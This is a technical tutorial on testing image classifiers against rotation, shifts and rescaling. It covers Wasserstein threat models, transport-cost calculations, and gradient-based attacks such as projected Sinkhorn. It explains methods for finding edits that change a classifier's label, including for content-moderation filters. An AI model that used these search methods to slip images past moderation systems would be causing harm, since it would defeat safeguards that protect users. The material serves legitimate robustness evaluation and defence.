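# Testing image classifiers against transport-based changes such as rotation and rescaling

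## Why comparing pixels one by one misjudges a rotated image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat", "handwritten 7" or "breaks the nudity policy". Most are neural networks, which developers train on large sets of labeled pictures until the network labels most of them correctly. Content-moderation systems and detectors of AI-generated images often use classifiers. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about a picture, also acts as a classifier when the question allows only a few fixed answers. The usual measure of quality is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

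Clean accuracy doesn't measure how well a classifier handles altered pictures. People often crop, tilt and shrink pictures, and some may do it to get a picture past a filter. Robustness testing measures how often the label changes when a picture is altered in ways that shouldn't affect it. Researchers have mostly defined these harmless changes by comparing pictures pixel by pixel. That definition fails for a small rotation, which changes almost every pixel even though the picture looks the same to a person. The main alternative measures how much of the image's brightness an edit moves, and how far.

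### Pixels, threat models and budgets

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, ranging from 0 (black) to 255 (white), or from 0 to 1 after dividing by 255. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Studies in this area often use three datasets: MNIST, with handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels; CIFAR-10, with colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes; and ImageNet, with larger photographs in a thousand classes. A classifier receives a CIFAR-10 picture as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

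Before any test, the tester has to define the threat model, which is the set of changes that a tester or attacker may make to an image, with their limits. The limit is called the budget, and testers write it as ε when it is a distance, or give it as a range of angles, shifts or scales. A robustness figure means little without a budget, since a classifier may stay accurate under every rotation of up to 5 degrees and fail at 20.

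Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, define an adversarial example by two conditions. The classifier gives the altered image a different label from the original, and the altered image is visually similar to the original. The second condition is the hard one, because an exact version would need a formal account of human perception. Most earlier work replaced it with a per-pixel distance, which compares the values that two images x and x′ have at the same position i:

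$$\|x-x'\|_\infty=\max_i|x_i-x'_i|,\qquad \|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change at any single pixel. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common l-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so no value may change by more than about 3% of its range. Two pictures that close look alike. But as Engstrom and colleagues point out, two pictures can also look alike when they are far apart in either distance.

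### A white bar moved by one pixel

The example is a black image of four rows and six columns with a white bar two pixels wide and four high, so every row is 0 1 1 0 0 0. The table gives both distances for five changes to this image.

| Change | Each row afterwards | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the bar right by one pixel | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Shift it by two pixels | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 | 4 |
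| Shift it by three pixels | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Erase the bar | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Fade the contrast slightly | 0.05 0.9 0.9 0.05 0.05 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Shifting the bar right by one pixel turns the pixels just inside its left edge from white to black and those just outside its right edge from black to white. The l-infinity distance is then at its maximum, so any budget large enough to allow the shift also allows every possible image. As the table shows, the l2 distance from the original is the same for a one-pixel shift as for erasing the bar, and the same for a two-pixel shift as for a three-pixel shift. *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images* (Lager, Mordant and Moscovich, 2025) describes the squared l2 distance as local and insensitive to the geometric structure of the signal. The squared l2 distance compares only pixels at the same position,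 so it does not measure where the brightness moved.

Rotating a real photograph has the same effect, but unevenly. Points near the centre hardly move, while points far from it move a long way. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 5-degree rotation moves the middle of each side almost ten pixels. Most points also land between grid positions, so the software fills the grid by averaging neighbouring pixels, which alters even the parts that barely moved. Rescaling moves points along lines out from the centre, with similar results. At sharp edges, a pixel's value can change by close to the maximum amount.

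A good score on a per-pixel test is weak evidence that a classifier can handle rotation. Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, searching for the combinations that fooled each classifier. An ordinary MNIST classifier fell from 99.3% to 26.0% accuracy. One trained to withstand per-pixel (l-infinity) changes fell from 98.7% to 1.2%, so the defence made the classifier more vulnerable on that dataset. On CIFAR-10 the defence helped slightly, leaving 6.0% accuracy compared with 2.8% for the ordinary classifier, but both are too low to be useful in practice.

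### Bounding the mass moved, or listing the edits

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) replaces pixel-by-pixel comparison with the Wasserstein distance, which treats pixel intensity as mass that can move from one pixel to another. Each movement counts as the amount of mass moved times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest total that turns one into the other. The images within a distance ε of the original form a Wasserstein ball. In the bar example, the distance now grows with the shift, since each unit of brightness travels one, two or three pixels.

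Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a six-pixel image. Shifting it one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance but a large one in l-infinity. Turning all its pixels greyer is a small change in l-infinity but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because mass from the left has to travel halfway across the picture. So a Wasserstein test adds rotations but leaves out some changes that a per-pixel test covers, because it treats them as large.

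The advantage of the Wasserstein ball is that a tester doesn't need to list the expected edits. The ball contains small movements of mass of every kind, including unnamed local warps and smears that editing programs have no slider for.

The other option is to test only edits that people recognise. The tester lists spatial transformations, which move the whole picture and are described by a few parameters, and sets bounds on those parameters. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotation to 30 degrees and shifts to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction (3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet). Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, use a notation that fits any such list. An edit is a function P(x, k) of an image x and a parameter k, which can take any value in a stated set K. Their nine edits, which include JPEG compression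 and brightness changes, do not include rotation or resizing, but a rotation test has the same form with k as the angle. They also require that widening K never makes a model look more robust, whatever robustness measure is used. This requirement is useful for checking reported figures because a tester can improve a score by narrowing the range.

A bound such as "correct at every angle up to 10 degrees" is much easier to interpret than "correct for every image within Wasserstein distance 0.1." Rescaling alone has a single parameter, the relative size s. In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) shrank ImageNet pictures step by step for 20 classifiers and summarized each model by the smallest s at which it kept a fixed fraction of its original accuracy. More accurate models tolerated smaller pictures (correlation −0.89). On his fitted line, a model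 with 70% clean accuracy needs pictures at about 0.74 of full size, and a model with 80% needs about 0.61. Parameter count explained almost nothing more once accuracy was accounted for. Twenty models are a small sample, and the test covers only shrinking.

A robustness result for a list of image changes may not hold for any change outside that list. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a change of network design that greatly improves robustness to shifts but does not significantly improve robustness to rotation or rescaling. Robustness to some shifts may not extend even to other shifts. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested a network with a sampling method that guarantees the same answer after any whole-pixel shift, provided that whatever leaves the picture on one side re-enters on the other. Its answers never changed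 under such shifts, but 6% of them changed under random half-pixel shifts.

The broad Wasserstein threat model does not contain the narrow one of rotations and shifts. Wong and colleagues scale each image so that its total mass is 1, and they describe a budget of 0.1 as moving 10% of the mass by one pixel. Moving a whole digit one pixel across a black background gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, ten times that budget. The 3-pixel shift that Engstrom and colleagues allow gives a distance of 3, before any rotation. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 therefore excludes shifts that a spatial test includes, while including small local rearrangements that no rotation or shift produces. Robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other, so a tester who cares about both has to run both tests.

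### Random edits and the most damaging edit

Under any threat model, a tester can use average-case testing, which applies a fixed or random edit and counts how often the label changes or is wrong. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, applied a fixed one-pixel change, without any search, and fooled the networks of the day about 30% of the time. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that the problem persists in newer and much larger models such as OpenCLIP and DINO-v2, where a one-pixel translation, made to resemble a slight camera movement, could significantly change the internal representation of about 40% of test images.

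Worst-case testing looks for the most damaging edit that the budget allows for each image. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest change the search found. It can be far below the average accuracy under random changes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Engstrom and colleagues tested was 92.6% accurate on unmodified images, 60.9% after a random rotation and shift, and 2.8% after the worst combination of rotation and shift on their grid.

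The gap is smaller for small shifts but still clear. Michaeli and Soudry report that XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, kept its prediction on 91.4% of images after a random whole-pixel shift. When they tried every shift of up to six pixels in each direction and counted the worst result for each image, accuracy fell from 82.0% on clean ImageNet images to 70.9%.

The worst-case rate can exceed the average rate because it counts a picture if any of its altered copies changes the answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked the May 2024 version of GPT-4o questions about 560 pictures, shifting them sideways by up to 16 pixels. The answer changed on 8% of the shifted copies, but 19% of the pictures had at least one shift that changed it. Rescaling to 0.9 of the original size produced only one copy per picture, so both rates were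 8%. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for a more recent model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with about 16–17% of images having at least one shift that changed the answer. The share was similar for padding or cropping and higher for rotation.

The average score suits changes that phones, scanners and websites make in ordinary use, without targeting the classifier, while the worst-case score suits an uploader who can try again after each refusal. The worst-case score comes from a single search, and a better search can only lower it, so a high score may be due to a weak search as easily as a strong classifier.

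### What the tester can see of the model

The quality of the search depends partly on the tester's access to the model. A tester with the full model can compute gradients to find which change to each pixel value, or to the angle of a rotation, would raise the classifier's error fastest. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the common terms "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the network and "black-box" for one with little or none. A black-box tester can still submit pictures and record the outputs, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Outside testers of a commercial system rarely have more access than this.

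The lack of gradients matters less for some threat models than for others. A rotation with a shift has three parameters, so a tester can try many combinations and check the label the classifier gives each one. A Wasserstein ball around a CIFAR-10 picture leaves thousands of values free to change, too many to search by blind trial, so Wong and colleagues base their search on gradients.

The Wasserstein distance is also used in distributional robustness, and the two uses are easy to confuse. There, the mass is the probability attached to whole images, and the distance compares two distributions of images. For example, Bai and colleagues measure the change to each image by l-infinity and let the attacker spread a Wasserstein budget over the dataset, so the attacker can change some images more than others.

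A tester first measures the distance between two images by computing how much mass an edit moves. The tester then searches for the most damaging change, first within a Wasserstein ball and then directly over angles, shifts and scales. The tester uses the results to train a more robust classifier and tries to certify one, which means proving that no change within the budget alters its answer on a given image. Next, the tester applies the tests to content-moderation systems and detectors of synthetic media. Human reviewers come last, although every earlier figure depends on them to confirm that a picture turned by 30 degrees would still get the same decision.

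## Measuring how much mass a change moves

To choose a sensible Wasserstein budget, a tester needs to know the Wasserstein distance produced by ordinary edits such as a 10-degree rotation. The tester also needs to know which conventions a published budget follows, because the same one-pixel shift can have a distance of 1 in one paper's units and 784 in another's.

### The cheapest transport plan

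Take two images x and y, each a list of n pixel values that are zero or more and add up to 1. A transport plan Π is a table with n rows and n columns, where Πᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. The cost matrix C has the same shape, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass along that route. Wong and colleagues define the distance as the lowest total cost of any plan that turns x into y:

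$$d_W(x,y)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=y_j$$

The first condition is that the mass that leaves pixel i, plus any that stays there, equals the mass at pixel i in the first image. The second is that the mass that ends up at pixel j equals the mass at pixel j in the second image.

Wong and colleagues set C to the straight-line distance between two pixels. C is 1 for a step sideways, about 1.41 for a diagonal step, and 0 for staying put. This choice gives the 1-Wasserstein distance, which many papers call the earth mover's distance. Other papers raise the distance to a power p, usually 2, so that one long move counts more than several short ones of the same total length.

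Two images rarely have the same total brightness. A handwritten 1, for example, has less white than an 8. Wong and colleagues therefore divide each image's pixel values by their sum, so that every image has a total mass of 1. The distance between two images is then the average number of pixels that the mass moves. A budget of 0.1 lets 10% of the mass move by one pixel, 5% by two, or 1% by ten.

In colour images, the transport plans never move mass between the red, green and blue channels. If they did, a tester could recolour the whole picture without using any of the budget, because red brightness could become blue brightness at the same position, over zero distance.

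The plan has many entries to optimise, just over a million for one 1,024-pixel channel of a CIFAR-10 picture. *Fast alignment of heterogeneous images in sliced Wasserstein distance* (Shi, Singer and Verbeke, 2025) puts the direct computation on the order of L⁶ operations for images L pixels wide, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. The paper instead uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which takes less computation. It projects both images onto lines at many angles and averages the one-dimensional distances. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) keeps the full distance but records only the net flow between neighbouring pixels, which takes 1,984 numbers for a CIFAR-10 channel. This method is exact when C is the number of steps along the grid, but not when C is the straight-line distance.

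### Six pixels worked by hand

In one dimension, nobody has to search over plans. Levine and Feizi use a known formula that compares running totals from left to right:

$$W_1(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_i-\sum_{i=1}^{k}y_i\right|$$

If the first k pixels of x hold 1/3 more mass than the first k pixels of y, then 1/3 of the mass has to cross the boundary between pixel k and pixel k+1. Each crossing moves mass by one pixel, so adding up the mass that crosses each boundary gives the total movement, measured as mass times distance.

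The example image is a row of six pixels with all its mass in the left half, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The table compares it with a copy shifted right by one pixel and with a uniform grey row, where every pixel holds 1/6.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, running total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Shifted, running total | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
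| Gap from original | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey, running total | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 | |
| Gap from original | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1.5 |

The shift has an l-infinity distance of 1/3 and a Wasserstein distance of 1. Uniform grey has an l-infinity distance of only 1/6, but its Wasserstein distance is 1.5.

Two different plans achieve the shift's transport cost of 1. Each third of the mass can move one pixel to the right, or the leftmost third can jump three pixels while the rest stays where it is. With squared distances, the total would be 3 for the jump but still 1 for the three single-pixel moves. Hamm, Henscheid and Kang (2022) note in *Wassmap* that the optimal transport map is unique when the power p is above 1 but not when p = 1. The distance is the same whichever optimal plan a solver returns.

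Full grey wipes out the picture, so its large Wasserstein distance seems right, but a faint version of it has a small distance. If a tester mixes 90% of the original row with 10% uniform grey, every gap in the table shrinks to a tenth of its size. The Wasserstein distance falls to 0.15, and no pixel changes by more than 1/60. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 contains every such blend that is at most 1/15 grey. The ball therefore includes faint greying, which a per-pixel budget also allows, as well as small shifts and warps.

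How much a picture can be greyed within a given transport limit depends on how its light and dark areas are arranged. If the left half is white and the right half black, greying it completely moves the mass a quarter of the width on average, which is 1.5 pixels in a picture 6 pixels wide and 56 pixels in one 224 wide. In a checkerboard of single white and black pixels, half the mass moves to a neighbouring pixel, so the average is 0.5 pixels at any width. Erasing fine texture therefore requires much less transport than evening out large areas of light and dark.

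### The cost of a shift, an enlargement and a rotation

We can derive the transport costs of spatial transformations with short arguments, at least for an ideal image that loses nothing at the edge of the frame and needs no interpolation.

The transport distance between an image and a copy shifted by t is exactly |t| pixels. It can't be more than |t|, because moving all the mass by t is one possible plan. It can't be less, because every plan moves the centre of mass by t, and the mass must travel at least that far on average. Hamm and colleagues prove the same result for every power above 1. They also show that the distances between shifted copies of an image are enough to recover the layout of the shifts. Isomap, an older method that relies on per-pixel distances, fails at this for shapes with sharp edges.

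Enlargement by a factor s about the centre moves mass at distance r out to distance sr, which is a move of (s−1)r. If m is the mean distance of the mass from the centre, the average move is (s−1)m. No transport plan has a smaller average, because the mean distance from the centre has to rise from m to sm, and moving mass by one pixel raises its distance from the centre by at most one pixel. By the same argument, the smallest average move for shrinking by a factor s < 1 is (1−s)m.

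A rotation by an angle θ moves mass at distance r from the centre to a point 2r sin(θ/2) away in a straight line. The transport distance between the original and rotated images is therefore at most 2 sin(θ/2) times m, but it may be shorter if moving the mass differently produces the same image. For example, a uniform disc looks identical after any rotation about its centre, so no mass has to move and the transport distance is zero.

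Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, explain why the exact distance is hard to compute. For squared distances, a theorem by Brenier requires the optimal map to be the gradient of a convex function, and a rotation is not one. They give a lower bound based on how far the mass spreads in each direction. For a thin straight stroke through the centre, turned by up to 90 degrees, this lower bound equals the upper bound, so the distance is as large as the upper bound allows. For a centred shape that spreads equally in every direction, the lower bound is zero. Rotating a handwritten 1 should therefore give a larger distance than rotating a round 0 of the same size.

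The next table applies these results to a uniformly bright square image, where m is about 0.383 times the width. This makes m 12.2 pixels for an image 32 pixels wide and 85.7 pixels for one 224 pixels wide.

| Change | Cost | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | \|t\| | 1 | 1 |
| Enlarge by 10% | (s−1)m | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Rotate by 10 degrees | at most 2 sin(θ/2)m | 2.1 | 14.9 |

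Published budgets are small by comparison. A budget of 0.1 on the 32-pixel image covers an enlargement of about 0.8% and is certain to cover only rotations of up to about half a degree. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) uses budgets between 0.001 and 0.005 to attack CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. The largest covers a shift of 0.005 pixels.

Real software also interpolates and crops. Interpolation doesn't increase the transport distance of a small shift. To shift a picture by a tenth of a pixel, linear interpolation mixes 90% of the original with 10% of a copy shifted by one whole pixel. This moves 10% of the mass by one pixel, so the transport distance is 0.1, the same as in the ideal case.

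*Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2023) uses a related measure that compares the internal geometry of two images, so a perfect rotation doesn't change it. On 40 by 40 images, rotations by multiples of 90 degrees left the measure unchanged because they need no interpolation. Other angles changed it, and the paper treats the discrepancy as a measure of the distortion from interpolation.

Cropping can make a change look smaller than it is. Suppose a tester slides a uniformly bright picture right by t pixels, discards the strip that leaves the frame, fills the gap with black, and rescales the remaining mass to 1. The distance from the original is then t/2 instead of t, because the mass that left the frame no longer counts.

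### Measured costs on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) applied common edits (fixed shifts, rotations and blurs) to the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured how much mass each edit moved. The table gives the averages.

| Change | MNIST, Wasserstein | MNIST, l2 | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
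| Shift by 5% of the width | 1.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 2.2 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 61.6 |
| Shift by 20% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 82.6 |
| Rotate by 5 degrees | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 38.4 |
| Rotate by 10 degrees | 0.8 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 54.8 |
| Rotate by 20 degrees | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 71.4 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 25.4 |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 1.6 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 31.3 |

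Hu and colleagues note that the Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, while the l2 distance doesn't. When the CIFAR-10 rotation increases fourfold, from 5 to 20 degrees, the Wasserstein distance grows by a factor of 3.5 and the l2 distance by a factor of less than 2. As with the white bar, once an edge has moved clear of its old position, moving it farther changes few additional pixels, but the mass travels farther.

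The two measures also rank edits differently by size. On CIFAR-10, a 5-degree rotation is further from the original in l2 than the heaviest blur (38.4 against 31.3), but in Wasserstein distance the blur is almost three times as far away as the rotation. A single l2 limit for both edits would therefore allow severe blurring before it allowed a slight rotation.

The measured values for rotation fall below the upper bound. For a uniform 32-pixel image, the bound is about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 at 5, 10 and 20 degrees, and the CIFAR-10 averages are 0.8, 1.6 and 2.8. Rotating an MNIST digit gives smaller values, as expected, because most of its white pixels are near the middle of the image.

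The shifts are harder to reconcile with the theory. A 5% shift on CIFAR-10 is 1.6 pixels, but its transport cost is only 1.0. Cropping could explain this, since it would lower the cost for a uniform picture to 0.8. Cropping is a less likely explanation on MNIST, where a 10% shift is 2.8 pixels and has a cost of 2.2, because the black border around a digit means that little of the digit should leave the frame. The table is better evidence of how the cost grows than of the exact cost of any edit.

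The table's units also need care. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55.4 apart in l2. Three of the listed values exceed that, so the l2 column must use a different pixel scale. Hu and colleagues also define the Wasserstein distance for colour images as the sum of three distances, one per channel. Under that definition, a 1.6-pixel shift should give a distance of about 4.8 before cropping and roughly half that afterwards. The listed 1.0 looks more like an average over the channels.

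### The dimming flaw and the corrected ball

Dividing each image by its total brightness removes any difference in overall brightness. If every pixel becomes thirty times darker, the total also becomes thirty times smaller, so the two images are identical after normalisation and their Wasserstein distance is 0. When Hu and colleagues dimmed the MNIST test set in this way, the classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to withstand Wasserstein changes misclassified 86% of the images.

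The brightest pixel in such a picture has a value of about 8 out of 255, so a person might also struggle to read the digit, and the 86% is only weak evidence about the classifier. It does strongly suggest that the definition is flawed, because a nearly black picture counts as unchanged under it. The flaw was more in the written threat model than in the experiments, since Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the search by Wong and colleagues already restored each image's original total.

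Their corrected ball adds two conditions to the limit on distance:

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : W_p(x,x')\le\epsilon,\ \ \|x'\|_1=\|x\|_1,\ \ 0\le x'\le 1\}$$

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of all pixel values, so the second condition requires equal total mass and excludes dimming. The third keeps every pixel between black and white. Without it, a plan could add mass to a pixel that is already fully white, producing a value no image file could store. A search has to satisfy all three conditions at once, because cutting off values above 1 removes mass and so violates the second.

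Wu and colleagues use much the same definition but don't rescale the images. They define the distance only between images of equal total mass and set the budget to ε times that total, so ε still means the share of the mass moved a distance of one pixel.

The corrected definition still fails for some changes to colour images. Hu and colleagues normalise each channel separately in the distance, but their text, read literally, requires equal mass only for the image as a whole. A change that darkens the red channel and brightens the green channel by the same total amount would have a distance of zero. Requiring equal mass in each channel prevents this.

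The equal-mass requirement can also exclude ordinary spatial edits from the corrected Wasserstein ball, even when the formulas above give them modest values. If a white digit on a black background grows by 10% in each direction, it covers 21% more area and has about 21% more mass. The ball excludes the enlarged image at every radius unless the tester also dims it to restore the original total. A rotation that cuts off a photograph's corners causes a similar problem.

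### Stating a budget so that others can compare it

Papers multiply ε by different constants, so the same budget number may describe balls of very different sizes. The table lists the choices a tester should state, with an example of how much each one changes the number.

| What to state | Conventions in use | The same edit under each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost between pixels | Straight line (Wong and colleagues) or grid steps (Levine and Feizi) | One pixel right and one down: 1.41 or 2 |
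| Power of the distance | p = 1, p = 2 with a final square root, or p = 2 without one | Three-pixel shift: 3, 3 or 9 |
| Normalisation | Total mass of 1, or the image's own mass (Wu and colleagues) | One-pixel shift of an image with total brightness 100: 1 or 100 |
| Colour channels | One total for the whole image, or a sum of three normalised channels (Hu and colleagues) | One-pixel shift of a colour picture: 1 or 3 |
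| Units | Pixels, or ε times the number of pixels (Hu and colleagues) | One-pixel shift on MNIST: 1 or 784 |

Some of these conversions are simple. Levine and Feizi prove their guarantees for distance measured in grid steps. They divide the radius by √2 before comparing it with results that use straight-line distance, because the two costs never differ by more than that factor. Hu and colleagues multiply ε by the number of pixels in some tables, so an entry of 100 on MNIST means ε = 100/784, or about 0.13. On CIFAR-10, the same entry means about 0.10 if the count covers 1,024 positions, and about 0.03 if it covers all 3,072 colour values.

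Other conversions depend on the image or the edit. The sliced distance that Shi and colleagues use, which squares distances and takes a final root, is about 0.71t for a shift of t, but no single factor converts it into the ordinary distance for every kind of change. Taking p = 2 with the root in the ordinary distance also changes which images fit in the ball. With a radius of 0.1, a tester can then move only 1% of the mass by one pixel, instead of the 10% possible with p = 1.

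The picture's width belongs in the statement as well, since a 10-degree rotation produces a Wasserstein distance seven times as large at 224 pixels as at 32. So does whether the budget applies to each image or to a whole dataset, because Bai and colleagues apply a Wasserstein budget to a whole dataset. A complete statement might read: 1-Wasserstein distance, with straight-line distances in pixels; total mass of 1 over the whole image; no movement between channels and equal mass in each; pixel values kept between 0 and 1; ε = 0.1 per image, on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

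## Searching for the worst change within a Wasserstein ball

In 2019, Wong and colleagues published a gradient-based method that searches a Wasserstein ball for images the classifier mislabels. By 2020, two other groups had shown that it misses most of the mislabeled images near the original. They also found that a common shortcut for keeping pixel values in range can push images outside the ball.

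### Stepping uphill and projecting back

Most of these searches are versions of projected gradient descent, or PGD. The tester needs white-box access, and starts from the original image x and its correct label y. The loss is a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct label less weight. Each round of PGD has two parts. The tester first computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of brightening each pixel, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The new image, w, may lie outside the ball, so the tester then replaces it with the nearest image inside, a step called projection:

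$$x^{(t+1)}=\operatorname{proj}\big(x^{(t)}+\text{step}\big),\qquad \operatorname{proj}(w)=\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal B(x,\epsilon)}\|w-z\|_2^2$$

"Nearest" here means nearest in l2 distance, even though the Wasserstein distance defines the ball.

Projection onto an l-infinity ball is trivial because each pixel can be handled separately, with any change larger than ε reduced to exactly ε. Even then, PGD can be slow. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong attack may need thousands of rounds to estimate robustness accurately.

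A tester can't treat pixels separately when searching a Wasserstein ball, because the distance added by brightening one pixel depends on where the extra mass comes from. Projection is also harder than measuring the distance between two known images, because the tester has to find the new image z and a transport plan that reaches it at the same time. One channel of a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so its plan has 50,176², or about 2.5 billion, entries. PGD would have to solve for all of them again in every round.

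### Projected Sinkhorn, one update at a time

Wong and colleagues make the projection affordable by solving a slightly different problem:

$$\min_{z,\,\Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\ \ \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j,\ \ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon$$

The first term keeps z close to w, and the three conditions keep z inside the ball. The second term is an addition, known as entropic regularisation. It gets smaller as each pixel's mass spreads over more destinations, and γ sets its weight (1/1000 on MNIST and 1/3000 on CIFAR-10). With this term, the best plan always has the form

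$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j}$$

so the method only has to find one number α for each row, one number β for each column, and a single number ψ. For a 1,024-pixel channel, that is 2,049 unknowns instead of about a million. The number ψ works like a price on distance: the higher it is, the less mass travels far.

The algorithm, called projected Sinkhorn after an older method for computing the distance itself, repeats three updates:

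1. The row update rescales each row of the plan so that it adds up to the mass of that pixel in the original image.
2. The column update sets β so that each column adds up to the matching pixel of the projected image, which is z = w − γβ. Because β appears on both sides of that equation, the update uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·eˣ.
3. The cost update compares the plan's total cost with ε. It raises ψ if the plan is too expensive and lowers it, though never below zero, if some of the budget is left over.

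When the numbers settle, z becomes the starting point for the next round of PGD.

Each update still processes the whole table, so Wong and colleagues also limit how far mass can move. In a 5 by 5 local transport plan, mass must stay within the square of 25 pixels centred on its starting point. This shrinks the table for a CIFAR-10 channel from about a million entries to 25,600, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of its square. The updates usually converged after 30 to 40 iterations, each taking about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images.

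Wong and colleagues started each CIFAR-10 image at a budget of 0.001 and increased it until the classifier's label changed or the search had run for 400 rounds. Accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3% at a budget of 0.1, and a budget of 0.01 fooled the classifier on a quarter of the images. MNIST needed larger budgets, with half the attacks succeeding at 0.5 and 94% at 1.0. Turning the digits into pure black and white before classification, which blocks many per-pixel attacks, helped only slightly. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with proven robustness to l-infinity changes of 2/255, accuracy fell only from 66% to 61% at a budget of 0.1, which could mean that the classifier resists Wasserstein changes or that the search was too weak to find them.

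### Why the search stays too close to the original

Wu and colleagues tested the projection without a classifier. They drew two random 20 by 20 pixel images that were 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. A correct projection would lie on the edge of the ball, at a distance of exactly 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn returned images at 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437 as they reduced γ, and failed numerically when they reduced it further. They then enlarged the radius to 1.0. Both images were now inside the ball, so a correct projection would have left the distance at 0.797, but Projected Sinkhorn reduced it to between 0.356 and 0.555.

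The cause is the entropy term, which favours spreading mass out even when it should stay in place. In a uniformly grey 32 by 32 picture with a total mass of 1, a rough calculation shows that spreading each pixel's mass evenly over its 5 by 5 square lowers the entropy term by γ log 25, or about 0.0011 at the CIFAR-10 setting. The term that should keep z close to w would reach only 0.0005 even if z differed from w by as much as the entire picture differs from black. The imbalance grows with the number of pixels, and Wu and colleagues had to use a γ of 1/100,000 or less on ImageNet.

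Because of this error, each projection in PGD pulls the image back toward the centre of the ball. This undoes the small steps that increase the classifier's loss, so the search stays near the original image. Wu and colleagues found that PGD with small steps hardly reduced accuracy. Large steps can overcome the pull, but they make the search unstable.

The inaccuracy makes the search miss some damaging images, so the reported accuracy under attack is too high. The images it does find are still valid, because a point too close to the centre is still inside the ball.

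### Exact projection and the Frank-Wolfe search

Wu and colleagues search over transport plans directly. A plan is any table of non-negative numbers in which each row i adds up to the value of pixel i in the original image. The total of each column j gives the value of pixel j in the new image. The loss is then a function of the plan, and the only other constraint is that the plan's transport cost stays within the budget. PGD can update the plan's entries and project the plan instead of the image.

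This projection has an exact solution that a computer can find quickly. For a known penalty ψ on transport cost, the method subtracts ψ times the cost from every entry. It can then handle each row separately, finding the nearest set of non-negative numbers that adds up to that pixel's original mass. A standard sorting procedure does this exactly. The method finds the right ψ by bisection. It tries the midpoint of a range, moves to the upper half if the resulting plan exceeds the limit on total transport cost and to the lower half if it falls below, and repeats.

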